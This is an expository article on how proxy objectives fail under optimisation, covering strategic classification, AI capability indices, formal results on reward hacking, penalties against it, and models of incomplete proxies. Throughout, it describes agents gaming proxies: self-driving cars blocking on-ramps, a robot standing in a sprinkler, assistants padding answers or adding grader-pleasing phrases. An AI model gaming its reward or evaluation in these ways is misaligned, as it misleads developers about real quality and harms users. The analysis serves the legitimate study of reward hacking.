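*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models a student who responds to the grading formula, unlike the students in Dawes's studies, who did not have his formula in mind when they took their exams. The student divides a fixed amount of effort among studying, cheating on a test and copying homework from the internet. A unit of effort spent studying raises the test and homework marks by 2 points each. A unit spent cheating raises the test mark by 3, and a unit spent copying raises the homework mark by 3. The teacher sees only the marks, and the grade is their weighted sum.

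Suppose the marks rise in proportion to effort and the weights add up to 1. A unit of studying adds 2 points to the grade whatever the weights are, while a unit of cheating adds 3 times the weight of the test and a unit of copying adds 3 times the weight of homework. With weights of 0.6 for the test and 0.4 for homework, cheating adds 1.8 points and copying adds 1.2, both less than studying, so the student studies. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, cheating adds 2.1 points, more than studying, so the student puts all the effort into cheating.

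If the two marks are uncorrelated and have the same spread, the scores from these two grading schemes have a correlation of 0.98, so comparing them on past students would show almost no difference. Small errors in the weights that hardly affect prediction can therefore completely change what people do to raise the score.

Sometimes no weights will make the student study. If cheating and copying each added 5 points per unit of effort, the student could replace one unit of studying with 0.4 units of each, get the same marks and have 0.2 units of effort left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some weighted sum makes studying the best choice whenever this kind of substitution is impossible. When it is possible, no other rule that rewards higher marks will make the student study either.

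Other rules may still be easier to set up, such as making the grade the lower of the two marks. A unit of studying then raises the grade by 2 points, while half a unit each of cheating and copying raises it by 1.5. The student therefore studies, and the teacher doesn't have to find the right weights. In this example, the rule works whenever some weighted sum would, but only because studying raises both marks equally.

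Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows how much each kind of effort raises each feature, which developers who train a language model against a rubric usually don't know. They also assume that each unit of effort is equally hard, however much the student has already put into an activity, so a small change in the weights can make the student switch completely from one activity to another. If each further unit were harder than the last, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, the student would shift more gradually. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to more general assumptions about how difficulty depends on effort, and to people who don't fully understand the rule.

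### Indices of AI capability

Composite indices combine many tests of a language model into one number, which AI companies have an interest in raising. When Artificial Analysis removed three tests from its Intelligence Index in January 2026, VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* noted that AI companies had long cited these tests in their marketing.

The Intelligence Index uses chosen weights. Version 5.0.1 (November 2026) groups nine evaluations into four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general) and gives each category a weight of 25%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Some evaluations are partly conjunctive. In FrontierCode 2.0, for example, a code change that fails any blocking check scores zero. But the index adds up the results, so a model can make up for weak coding with strong knowledge work.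 Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scores 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general, and 26.0 overall.

Some of the weighting is less visible because it comes from how scores are scaled. One evaluation, AA-Briefcase, produces an Elo rating from comparisons between models' work. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000 to get a value between 0 and 1. Its stated weight is 15%, so 100 Elo points are worth 0.75 index points. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double the effect of each Elo point on the index without changing the stated weight.

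Artificial Analysis has changed the category weights several times. From June 2026 they were 34% for agents (the earlier name for knowledge work), 24% each for coding and science, and 18% for general. In September they became 30% each for agents and general, and 20% each for coding and science. Mistral Large 4 now scores 26.0. With the same category scores, it would score 27.2 under the June weights and 28.1 under the September weights.

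Changing the tests has a larger effect. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index with 63. In September, when Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, led with 53. The top score fell because Artificial Analysis had added harder tests, such as GDP.pdf, and removed an easier one. New graders can also move the scores, and they raised them slightly in the August update. Scores from different versions are therefore not comparable.

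Artificial Analysis revises the index partly to prevent gaming. Version 4.3 raised the weight of evaluations with private tasks or answers from 40% to 45%. The weights are public. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that keeping an evaluation rule secret is not a robust defence, because people can work out the rule from the decisions it produces.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, has no chosen weights. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and estimates the capability C of each model together with the difficulty D and slope α of each benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

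expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The statistical model assigns higher difficulty to benchmarks on which capable models do badly, and higher capability to models that do well on difficult benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can therefore be compared, as long as overlapping results from other models connect their tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the original method. Epoch AI fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

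A benchmark's slope and difficulty determine its effective weight. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of about 145 and a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 145 to 150 should go from 48% to 72% on it, while one that improves from 170 to 175 should go only from 99.4% to 99.8%. The benchmark therefore separates models near its own level well but barely separates much stronger ones. In an average with fixed weights, such a benchmark keeps its stated weight until someone removes it.

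A fitted scale still depends on choices. Epoch AI chooses the benchmarks and assumes that a single number describes a model's capability. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* questions that assumption, because some benchmarks are easy for people and hard for AI models, and fits four separate abilities instead. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ and argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of its intervals. A gain from 130 to 140 may therefore not be the same improvement as one from 150 to 160. New results can also change the estimates for all models except the two that fix the scale.

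The two indices also weight abilities differently. A benchmark of an ability unrelated to the others would tend to have little influence on Epoch AI's estimate, because the other scores would not predict its results well. Artificial Analysis can give such an ability any weight it chooses. For instance, it assigns 5% to avoiding false answers on a test of factual knowledge and a separate 10% to correct ones. A model that declined to answer every question on that test would receive the full 5 points.

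## What it means for a proxy to track its target

People choose features and weights so that the proxy will track the target, but they can mean different things by tracking:

- *Correlation*: over a given set of cases, a higher proxy tends to go with a higher target.
- *Order agreement*: of any two options, the one with the higher proxy also has the higher target.
- *Low regret*: the option with the highest proxy is nearly as good as the best option. *Regret* is the difference between their target values.

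Evaluators usually check a proxy by measuring its correlation with the target or the share of pairs it orders correctly. A system that maximises the proxy needs low regret, but neither measure guarantees it.

### One bad answer in a thousand

Suppose a language model can give 1,000 answers to a question. For 999 of them, the proxy equals the target, and the values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The last answer has a proxy score of +5 and a target value of −5. The variance of each quantity is about (999 + 25)/1,000 = 1.024, and their covariance is about (999 − 25)/1,000 = 0.974. The correlation is therefore 0.974/1.024, or about 0.95.

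The proxy also orders 99.8% of pairs correctly, since it misorders only the 999 pairs that include the bad answer. But the best ordinary answer typically has a value of about 3.2, so the bad answer has the highest proxy score and the lowest target value. Choosing it gives a regret of about 8.2, the largest possible.

The harm depends on how many answers the system searches. If it draws 50 of the 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the average target value is 1.9, because the draw includes the bad answer only 5% of the time. If it draws 500, the average is −1.0, and if it draws all 1,000, the target value is −5.

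A proxy can also have low regret with a poor correlation:

| Proxy | Correlation | Pairs in the right order | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equals the target except for one bad answer | 0.95 | 99.8% | 8.2 |
| Gives 1 to the best answer and 0 to all others | 0.10 | 0.2%, the rest tied | 0 |
| Equals the logarithm of the target | 0.76 | 100% | 0 |

Complete order agreement guarantees zero regret when the system picks a single answer, but not when it chooses between policies, because a policy's value is an average over its answers. Suppose three answers have targets of 0, 1 and 10 and proxies of 0, 9 and 10, which put them in the same order. A policy that always gives the middle answer has an average proxy of 9 and an average target of 1. A policy that gives the worst and best answers half the time each averages 5 on both. Choosing the policy with the higher average proxy therefore gives an average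 target of 1 instead of 5.

### Hackable pairs

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines what it means for a proxy and a target to agree on the ranking of policies. The two are *hackable* if some change from one policy to another raises the proxy and lowers the target. Otherwise, they are *unhackable*. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may rise while the target stays the same.

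One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has a value, and the robot's score is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans, as in a rubric with three yes-or-no criteria.

| Target values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? | Change that raises the proxy and lowers the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | From bedroom and kitchen (proxy 0, target 2) to attic (proxy 1, target 1) |
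| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | From kitchen (proxy 1, target 3) to attic and bedroom (proxy 2, target 2.5) |

Leaving out a room or rounding the values is safe as long as the ignored differences can never outweigh a difference the proxy counts. The proxy in the first row can ignore the kitchen because the kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms.

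The proxy is no longer safe if the robot may act at random. In the first row, cleaning the attic half the time has an average value of 0.5 under both the proxy and the target, while always cleaning the kitchen has a value of 0 under the proxy and 1 under the target. Switching from always cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic half the time therefore raises the proxy value and lowers the target value.

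Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. They assume a reinforcement learning problem with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which every state is reachable and the reward depends only on the current state and action. They consider all *stationary* policies, which choose each action with a fixed probability in each state. If a proxy and a target are unhackable on this set, and neither gives the same value to every policy, they must rank all policies identically. Under these assumptions, no proxy can therefore be both simpler than the target and completely safe.

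The value of a policy is a weighted sum of its *visit counts*, the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The weights are the rewards. Suppose the target gives 1 point for a visit to either of two states and nothing elsewhere, while the proxy gives 1 point for the first state and only 0.9 for the second. A change of policy that adds 1 visit to the first state and removes 1.05 visits from the second raises the proxy by 1 − 0.945 = 0.055 and lowers the target by 0.05. Because action probabilities can vary continuously, a policy that takes every action some of the time can shift its visit counts slightly in any direction the environment permits. Some possible shift will therefore raise the proxy and lower the target unless both sets of rewards give the same relative value to every possible shift.

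The theorem still applies if we consider only good policies, because it holds for any set of policies that leaves room for small adjustments in every direction. This includes the set of policies whose proxy scores are close to the maximum, and the set of policies that are almost deterministic.

Imperfect models of the environment cause the same problem as imperfect rewards. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) considers an agent that plans in a learned simulation with the correct reward but wrong predictions about the consequences of actions. A policy's value is not linear in these predictions, so the original proof for rewards doesn't apply. The paper compares the directions in which a small change of policy raises its value in the simulation and in the real environment, and finds that disagreement is unavoidable on large policy sets. It also derives the theorem about rewards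 as a special case.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not apply to finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues show that for a finite set, a proxy can be unhackable without being constant or ranking the policies exactly as the target does. They start with the target's rewards and change them gradually until two policies are tied, just before their order would reverse. They use the rewards at that point as the proxy.

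*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that this result needs a condition the original statement omitted, which is that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. Suppose the only three policies are to always answer A, to always answer B, and to give each answer half the time. Any reward that is not constant either rises or falls along the line from A to B, so a non-constant proxy must rank the policies either exactly as the target does or in the reverse order.

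The escape is useful when the set of policies is small and known in advance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected proxy is unhackable for a set of two policies, the reference policy and the policy that is optimal for that proxy. This rules out the outcome people fear most, in which the final policy scores higher than the reference policy on the proxy but lower on the target. The proof doesn't cover the intermediate policies that training passes through.

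Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is strict, "arguably too strict". A single pair of policies can make a proxy hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to compare the two. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies with a low proxy and a high target, which a system that maximises the proxy would rarely find. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They add that simple policies of this kind matter if they appear early in training, because people may come to trust the proxy before a further increase in the proxy lowers the target.

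They nevertheless conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and "cannot be safely optimized". Under its assumptions, the theorem supports the first claim but not the second, because a proxy is hackable if a harmful change exists, whether or not training finds it. Pan and colleagues, whom they cite, found that optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. The definition also puts an excellent proxy and a terrible one in the same class, so a developer can't use it to choose between them.

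### Correlation under a base policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from how people pick proxies: they imagine typical behaviour and look for a score that fits it. The paper calls a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the target is r > 0 over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy achieves a lower target value than the base policy.

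In one traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The target is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. When everyone drives normally, average speed rises as commute times fall. But a policy trained to raise average speed makes the self-driving cars block the on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway then moves freely, while the cars stuck on the ramps never arrive.

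The definition leads to a guarantee for any policy that does only things the base policy sometimes does:

target gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The gains in the proxy and the target are relative to the base policy and measured in its standard deviations. The *chi-squared divergence* χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is the average ratio of new to base probability over what the new policy does, minus 1. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 2, the target must rise by at least 0.19. With χ² = 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the target may have fallen.

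Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider this guarantee weak and derive another by finding the worst target that has the stated correlation with the proxy:

target gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

In the two cases above, this gives 0.20 and −0.24. Both bounds become positive when the proxy gain exceeds √((1 − r²) × χ²), so they guarantee an improvement in the same cases. The newer bound usually guarantees a little more.

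The example of one bad answer among a thousand shows how much the worst case matters. If the base policy gives each of the 1,000 answers equally often, a policy that always gives the bad one has χ² = 999. Under the bound of Liu and colleagues, the target can then fall by up to 4.9 standard deviations, which is almost exactly the actual fall.

Using either bound requires knowing r. Someone who measures it on 300 of the 1,000 answers has a 70% chance of missing the bad one. If they miss it, they will find a correlation of exactly 1, and the formulas will imply that no loss is possible, however far the policy moves.

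Measuring the proxy's error instead of its correlation doesn't help. The mean squared error over the 1,000 answers is 10²/1,000 = 0.1. If the base policy gave the bad answer once in a million answers instead of once in a thousand, the error would fall to 0.0001, but the bad answer would still have the highest proxy score. A reward model can therefore fit its training data almost perfectly and still have the largest possible regret. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) points out that optimisation changes which answers the policy gives, so accuracy on the old answers may not carry over.

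### A different penalty

The bound suggests a way to train. Instead of maximising the proxy alone, Laidlaw and colleagues maximise the average proxy minus a penalty:

average proxy − σ × √(1 − r²) × √χ²

σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy. A weaker correlation means a larger penalty. This penalty differs from the usual KL penalty on a language model in two ways.

KL and chi-squared penalties differ in how heavily they weigh rare behaviour. Suppose the base policy gives a certain answer once in 10,000 times and the trained policy gives it 10% of the time, with everything else in proportion. The KL divergence is 0.60, less than the 0.69 for a policy that always gives an answer the base policy gave half the time. The chi-squared divergence is 99.8 for the rare answer and 1 for the common one. KL grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio and chi-squared with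 the ratio itself, so chi-squared penalizes reliance on answers the base policy almost never gave much more heavily.

The other difference is that the divergence in the usual penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each state, while Laidlaw and colleagues compare *occupancy measures*, which are visit counts rescaled to add up to 1. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step has similar action probabilities. But over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range, and the occupancy measure changes with it. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent.

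They tested the penalties in the traffic and insulin simulations and three other settings. In a simulated pandemic, the proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns. In a small grid world, a robot watering tomatoes also earned points for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes looked watered. In the third, they trained a language model with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the target. In the table, higher target scores are better, and each figure is the median of five runs at the best penalty strength.

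| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | Same as on actions | 6.86 |
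| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | Same as on actions | 9.17 |

Every proxy correlated with its target under the base policy, but optimizing any of them without a penalty gave a worse result than that policy. In the insulin task, comparing occupancy measures produced nearly all of the improvement, and the choice between KL and chi-squared hardly mattered. In the tomato task, neither chi-squared nor occupancy measures helped much alone, but combining them gave a large improvement.

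The case for chi-squared is weaker for language models. Its lead over KL was 0.13, while the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27. In a version that compared only the states visited, KL had the better median in the traffic and pandemic simulations, although its traffic runs varied enormously. The researchers also compared the penalties at their best strengths, which a developer who can't measure the target has no direct way of finding.

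Liu and colleagues train the policy against the worst target consistent with the correlation. They report better worst-case results than the earlier method in every environment, as expected, since their method optimises for the worst case. If the target is known to be a weighted sum of given features, they can also find the weights under which the policy would perform worst.

### Why the target can rise and then fall

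The bounds limit the damage but don't explain why a proxy often helps at first and does harm later. Karwowski and colleagues explain this with geometry. Suppose a policy chooses among three answers:

| Answer | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The policy initially produces each answer a third of the time. Training changes the probabilities in the direction that raises the average proxy score fastest. At first, this makes A much more likely, B a little more likely and C less likely.

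| Stage | Probabilities of A, B, C | Average proxy | Average target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 4.00 | 3.33 |
| C is used up | 0.58, 0.42, 0 | 6.17 | 4.83 |
| End | 1, 0, 0 | 7.00 | 4.00 |

While the policy still sometimes gives C, a bad answer, training mostly makes C less likely, and the proxy and the target both rise. Once C's probability reaches zero, the proxy can rise only if A replaces B, which lowers the target. The scores of the individual answers stay the same throughout.

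In larger problems, the possible visit counts form a shape with many flat faces, and training changes direction whenever it reaches another face. The target may begin to fall at any of these turns. Karwowski and colleagues measure the disagreement between proxy and target as the *angle* between their rewards, after removing the parts that can't affect the ranking of policies. An angle of zero means the rankings are identical. If the angle is less than 90° and training starts away from the faces, the target is certain to rise at first. In the example, the angle is 35°, and its cosine, 0.82, is the correlation over the three answers.

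If the developer knows an upper limit θ on the angle, training should stop as soon as the proxy gained per unit of change in the visit counts drops below sin(θ) times the length of the proxy's reward vector. This length is 5.1 in the example, so with θ = 35° the threshold is 2.9. The policy gains 5.1 per unit until C is used up and 1.4 per unit after that, so the rule stops training when C is used up, with the target at 4.83. With θ = 16° or less, training would continue to the end, because no target within that angle could fall during training.

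To see how common such declines are, Karwowski and colleagues trained policies in small artificial environments with randomly generated targets and proxies. The target rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. This figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real proxies. The stopping rule prevented the decline every time, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. This is because training has to stop as soon as any target within the angle limit could fall, even if the actual target would have kept rising. If the real angle is larger than the limit, the rule no longer guarantees protection against a decline.

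### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant classify failures by their cause, and several causes can operate at once.

In the **regressional** form of Goodhart's law, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for errors that raise the score, such as lucky grading mistakes in the best of 16 answers. If the target and the errors both follow bell curves, the highest-scoring answer is still the best choice on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. If a grader occasionally gives a huge score for no good reason, the very highest scores may mostly reflect these errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the effect *weak* if optimising the proxy further doesn't help the target, and *strong* if it harms the target.

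**Extremal.** Optimisation leads to cases unlike those in which people observed the relationship between proxy and target. Suppose that ordinary answers have up to five citations, that those with more citations tend to have better evidence, and that a rubric gives a point for each citation. An answer with 60 citations scores very high but may be little more than a reading list. The rubric assumes a straight-line relationship, which was only an approximation even for ordinary answers. In other cases, the relationship itself changes. An extra bishop and pawn are usually enough to win at chess, but when only they and the kings remain, they can't force a win if the defending king holds the corner where the pawn would promote and the bishop can't attack that square.

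A **causal** failure occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't raise the target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model that uses length as a sign of quality, so optimising against it produces longer answers that are no better. This can happen even at ordinary lengths, because the problem is how the answer became long. Collecting more examples of naturally long answers would confirm the correlation between length and quality without revealing the problem.

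**Adversarial.** Someone with a different goal exploits the proxy. Suppose a hospital publishes its rubric and buys the medical assistant that scores highest. A vendor who wants the contract can train its assistant to add phrases that the grader rewards, even if they don't help patients. Similarly, the program that beat KataGo steered games towards positions that KataGo misjudged. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes its language models as unlikely to be capable of such strategies, and warns that its measurements may not hold for models that are.

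## Features the score leaves out

A medical rubric without a criterion for side effects gives an answer the same score whether or not the answer warns about them. This may be harmless, because a system can improve its diagnoses and still mention side effects as often as before. The omission matters if the system can gain points by giving up something the rubric doesn't count.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when maximising an incomplete proxy is certain to make things worse. Their model has five premises:

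- The target depends on several *attributes* of the world and rises with each of them.
- The attributes draw on a shared resource, such as money or the space in an answer. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. When none of the resource is left, raising one attribute means lowering another.
- Each attribute k has a floor bₖ, below which it cannot fall.
- The proxy mentions only some of the attributes. It rises with each of these and ignores the rest.
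- The system changes the world gradually and keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can get.

The proxy in this model contains no errors about what it mentions. It rewards only things that people want.

### Two theorems

By the first theorem, if the state of the world settles at some point s*, every attribute k that the proxy leaves out ends at its floor, so s*ₖ = bₖ. If one were still above its floor, the system could lower it a little, use the freed resource to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, and get a higher proxy score.

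This outcome is not necessarily bad, since the gains may be worth more than the losses. The second theorem gives the condition under which they are not. Let U(s) be the target, and consider the states that are possible and also worth at least u:

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

A set like this is *compact* if it includes its own boundary and fits inside a finite box. If it is compact for every u, then maximising any incomplete proxy leaves the target at u or below, however low u is, provided that at least one attribute the proxy omits has a low enough minimum. If the set is not compact for some u, a system can maximise some incomplete proxy while the target keeps returning to u or above.

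A small example has two attributes, x and y. The target is x + y, the proxy is x, and the constraint is e^x + e^y ≤ 2. In a medical answer of limited length, x might be detail about the treatment and y detail about its side effects. The table shows points where e^x + e^y = 2, which means the system has used all of the resource.

| x (proxy) | y | x + y (target) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.49 | −0.51 |
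| −0.5 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1.05 | −0.55 |
| 0.69 | −5 | −4.3 |

Raising the proxy from −1 to 0 improves the target by 0.51. The next half point cancels that gain, and the last 0.19 points lower the target by nearly 3.8. At the bottom of the table, a tiny increase in x lowers y by about 300 times as much. If the floor for y were −50 instead of −5, the proxy would rise by only 0.003 more, but the target would fall to about −49.

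If the constraint is instead x + y ≤ 0, the system can gain one unit of x for each unit of y it gives up, however far it goes. With a floor of −5, maximising x leads to x = 5 and y = −5, and with a floor of −1,000 it leads to x = 1,000 and y = −1,000. The first theorem still holds, since y ends at its floor. But the target is 0 in both cases, which is its maximum. The states worth at least −1 now form an unbounded strip, so the set isn't compact and the second theorem doesn't guarantee a loss.

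The result therefore depends mainly on the compactness condition. Roughly, this condition requires that going far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it holds if, among other things, each attribute adds less and less to the target per unit of resource as it grows. This is plausible for many things people value. For example, the tenth paragraph about a treatment usually helps a patient less than the first.

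### Testing the premises

Work on one attribute can also help with another. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) uses the economists' terms: tasks are *substitutes* if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and *complements* if it lowers that cost. For example, checking a dose against a guideline may also turn up a side effect worth mentioning.

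Complements can greatly limit the damage. Suppose in the first example nobody can explain a treatment in much detail without also explaining its side effects, so x can never exceed y by more than 1. Maximising x then gives x = 0.38 and y = −0.62. The target is −0.24, which is worse than the best possible value but better than the −0.51 at the top of the table. The theorems don't cover this case because they assume that a system can always lower one attribute without changing the others.

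A system may also have resources to spare. At x = −1 and y = −1, it has used less than half of what the constraint allows and can raise both attributes at once. An inexperienced writer can likewise become more accurate and more concise at the same time. Raising one attribute has to lower the other only when no such improvements remain.

The size of the loss depends on the floor, the lowest value y can take. If the system starts at x = −1 and y = 0.49, maximising x improves the target overall as long as y cannot fall below −1. With a lower floor, the target ends lower than it started. A floor can be natural, since an answer cannot contain fewer than zero warnings. Someone can also impose one by rejecting answers without a warning.

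Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The target is the sum of these four numbers, whose squares can add up to at most 100, and the proxy is the sum of the first two. If the website starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, the target is 16. The target can rise to 20, with 5 for each attribute, but the proxy is highest at 7.07, 7.07, 0 and 0, where the target is only 14.1. Maximizing the proxy cannot lower the target further, because negative numbers have positive squares and would also use up part of the 100. Strictly speaking, this breaks the premise that C rises with every attribute, so the example shows a limited loss rather than an unlimited one.

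A target measured on a scale from 0 to 1 can't fall without limit either, so whether a loss counts as unlimited depends partly on the units. But converting x + y to such a scale with the logistic curve would turn the −4.3 in the table into 0.013, close to the worst possible score.

The premise that the proxy always rewards more of an attribute fits a reward model better than a rubric. A yes-or-no criterion stops paying once the answer meets it. If the rubric gives its points for x as soon as x reaches 0, the system has no reason to push x to 0.69. It also has no reason to preserve y, so the result depends on its other habits. (Rubrics that reward including things more than they punish errors also leave out part of what matters.)

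Finally, the second theorem describes where an optimisation ends up if it never stops early. It gives no rate, and in the example the first full point of proxy gain was beneficial. So someone who knows only that a proxy is incomplete can't tell whether the next round of training will help or harm.

### Freezing attributes or revising the proxy

One remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to limit the system's impact so that it leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged. If the proxy also weighs the mentioned attributes correctly, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in the target. But the system can then raise the proxy only by using spare resources or trading one mentioned attribute for another. In the two-attribute example, if y stays at 0.49 and x is already −1, the system can't do anything. It's also hard to hold an attribute constant if nobody has listed it.

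The other remedy is to revise the proxy regularly. At each review, a person picks the attributes that would add most to the target per unit of resource in the current state. In the example, these amounts are e^(−x) for x and e^(−y) for y. At x = −1 they are 2.72 and 0.61, so the proxy should include x. At x = 0 both are 1, so the person should stop the system. If the system overshoots, the person should switch the proxy to y.

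The reviews have to be frequent enough. If they happen each time x rises by 0.5, the target goes from −0.51 to −0.17 and then to 0. If the first review comes only after x has risen by 1.5, the target is already at −0.55. The guarantee also requires an *efficient* system, meaning one that never lowers an unmentioned attribute without converting the freed resource into proxy score. Otherwise, a system could destroy y for a negligible gain in x, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once.

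The remedies work best together. Each review limits the proxy to the attributes with the highest and lowest value per unit of resource, and the system holds the rest constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the target then approaches its maximum, if further gains in each attribute add no more value than earlier ones and use at least as many resources.

For these results to hold, the person choosing which attributes to mention must know how much every attribute matters at the moment, including the ones the proxy leaves out. This is realistic if the person knows what matters but can't write all of it into one formula. Someone who has never thought of side effects would have no reason to change the proxy. The person must also be able to stop the system or change its objective at any time.

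### When an important task cannot be measured

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study the same problem in employment in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In one example, a school wants to pay teachers a bonus based on test results. The tests measure basic skills, but teachers should also encourage curiosity and creative thinking, which no test measures. Kleinberg and Raghavan's teacher could steer a student by choosing the right weights for two marks, but the school has a mark for only one of the tasks, so it can only change the size of the bonus.

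The best bonus per test point is:

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on creative thinking. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes harder as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much effort on one task adds to the difficulty of the other. The teacher's dislike of risk is r, and the random variation in test results is σ². In the table, B₁, B₂, C₁₁ and C₂₂ all equal 1.

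| Relation between the tasks | C₁₂ | Best bonus, exact test | Best bonus, noisy test (rσ² = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | −0.5 | 1.50 | 0.86 |
| Independent | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Substitutes | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Close substitutes | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Even with an exact test, the bonus should be small if the tasks compete closely. If creative thinking is worth three times as much as basic skills (B₂ = 3) and C₁₂ is 0.5, the formula gives a bonus of −0.5, which is a penalty for good test results. A teacher could avoid the penalty by letting test results fall, so in practice the best bonus may be zero.

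In a second model, a homeowner hires a contractor to renovate a house. Finishing on time is easy to measure, but care and attention to detail are not, and without them the job is worth nothing. The contractor can divide effort freely between the two, so any bonus for finishing on time would draw all the effort to speed. The best contract therefore pays a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that homeowners rarely pay for timely completion, while commercial construction contracts, where quality is easier to specify, often include such terms. This fits the theory, although they mention that homeowners' frequent design changes during the work may also explain it.

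Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for a fixed wage depends on the assumption that people do some work without a bonus and are willing to divide it as the employer asks. The nearest equivalent in a language model is the behaviour of its base policy. If the base policy already warns about side effects, a weaker reward or a stronger KL penalty helps to preserve those warnings, but weakening the reward won't produce warnings that the base policy never gives.

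Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI systems. They assume that a system divides limited effort among several dimensions of quality. It cares about each one partly because of its true value w and partly because of the reward r that the evaluation gives for it:

effective weight = λr + (1 − λ)w

For a dimension that nobody evaluates, r is 0. Wang and Huang prove that the system puts too little effort into unevaluated dimensions whenever λ is above 0, at least if effort is equally productive in every dimension.

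However, the loss may be small. Suppose two dimensions are equally valuable, only the first is rewarded, and quality on each is the square root of the effort put into it. With w = r = 1 and λ = 0.5, the effective weights are 1 and 0.5, and the system puts 80% of its effort into the first dimension instead of 50%. Total quality is only 5% below the best possible. With λ = 0.9 it is 23% below, and with λ = 1, when the system optimizes only the reward, it is 29% below. Wang and Huang also concede that the distortion is weaker if effort on an evaluated dimension improves an unevaluated one.

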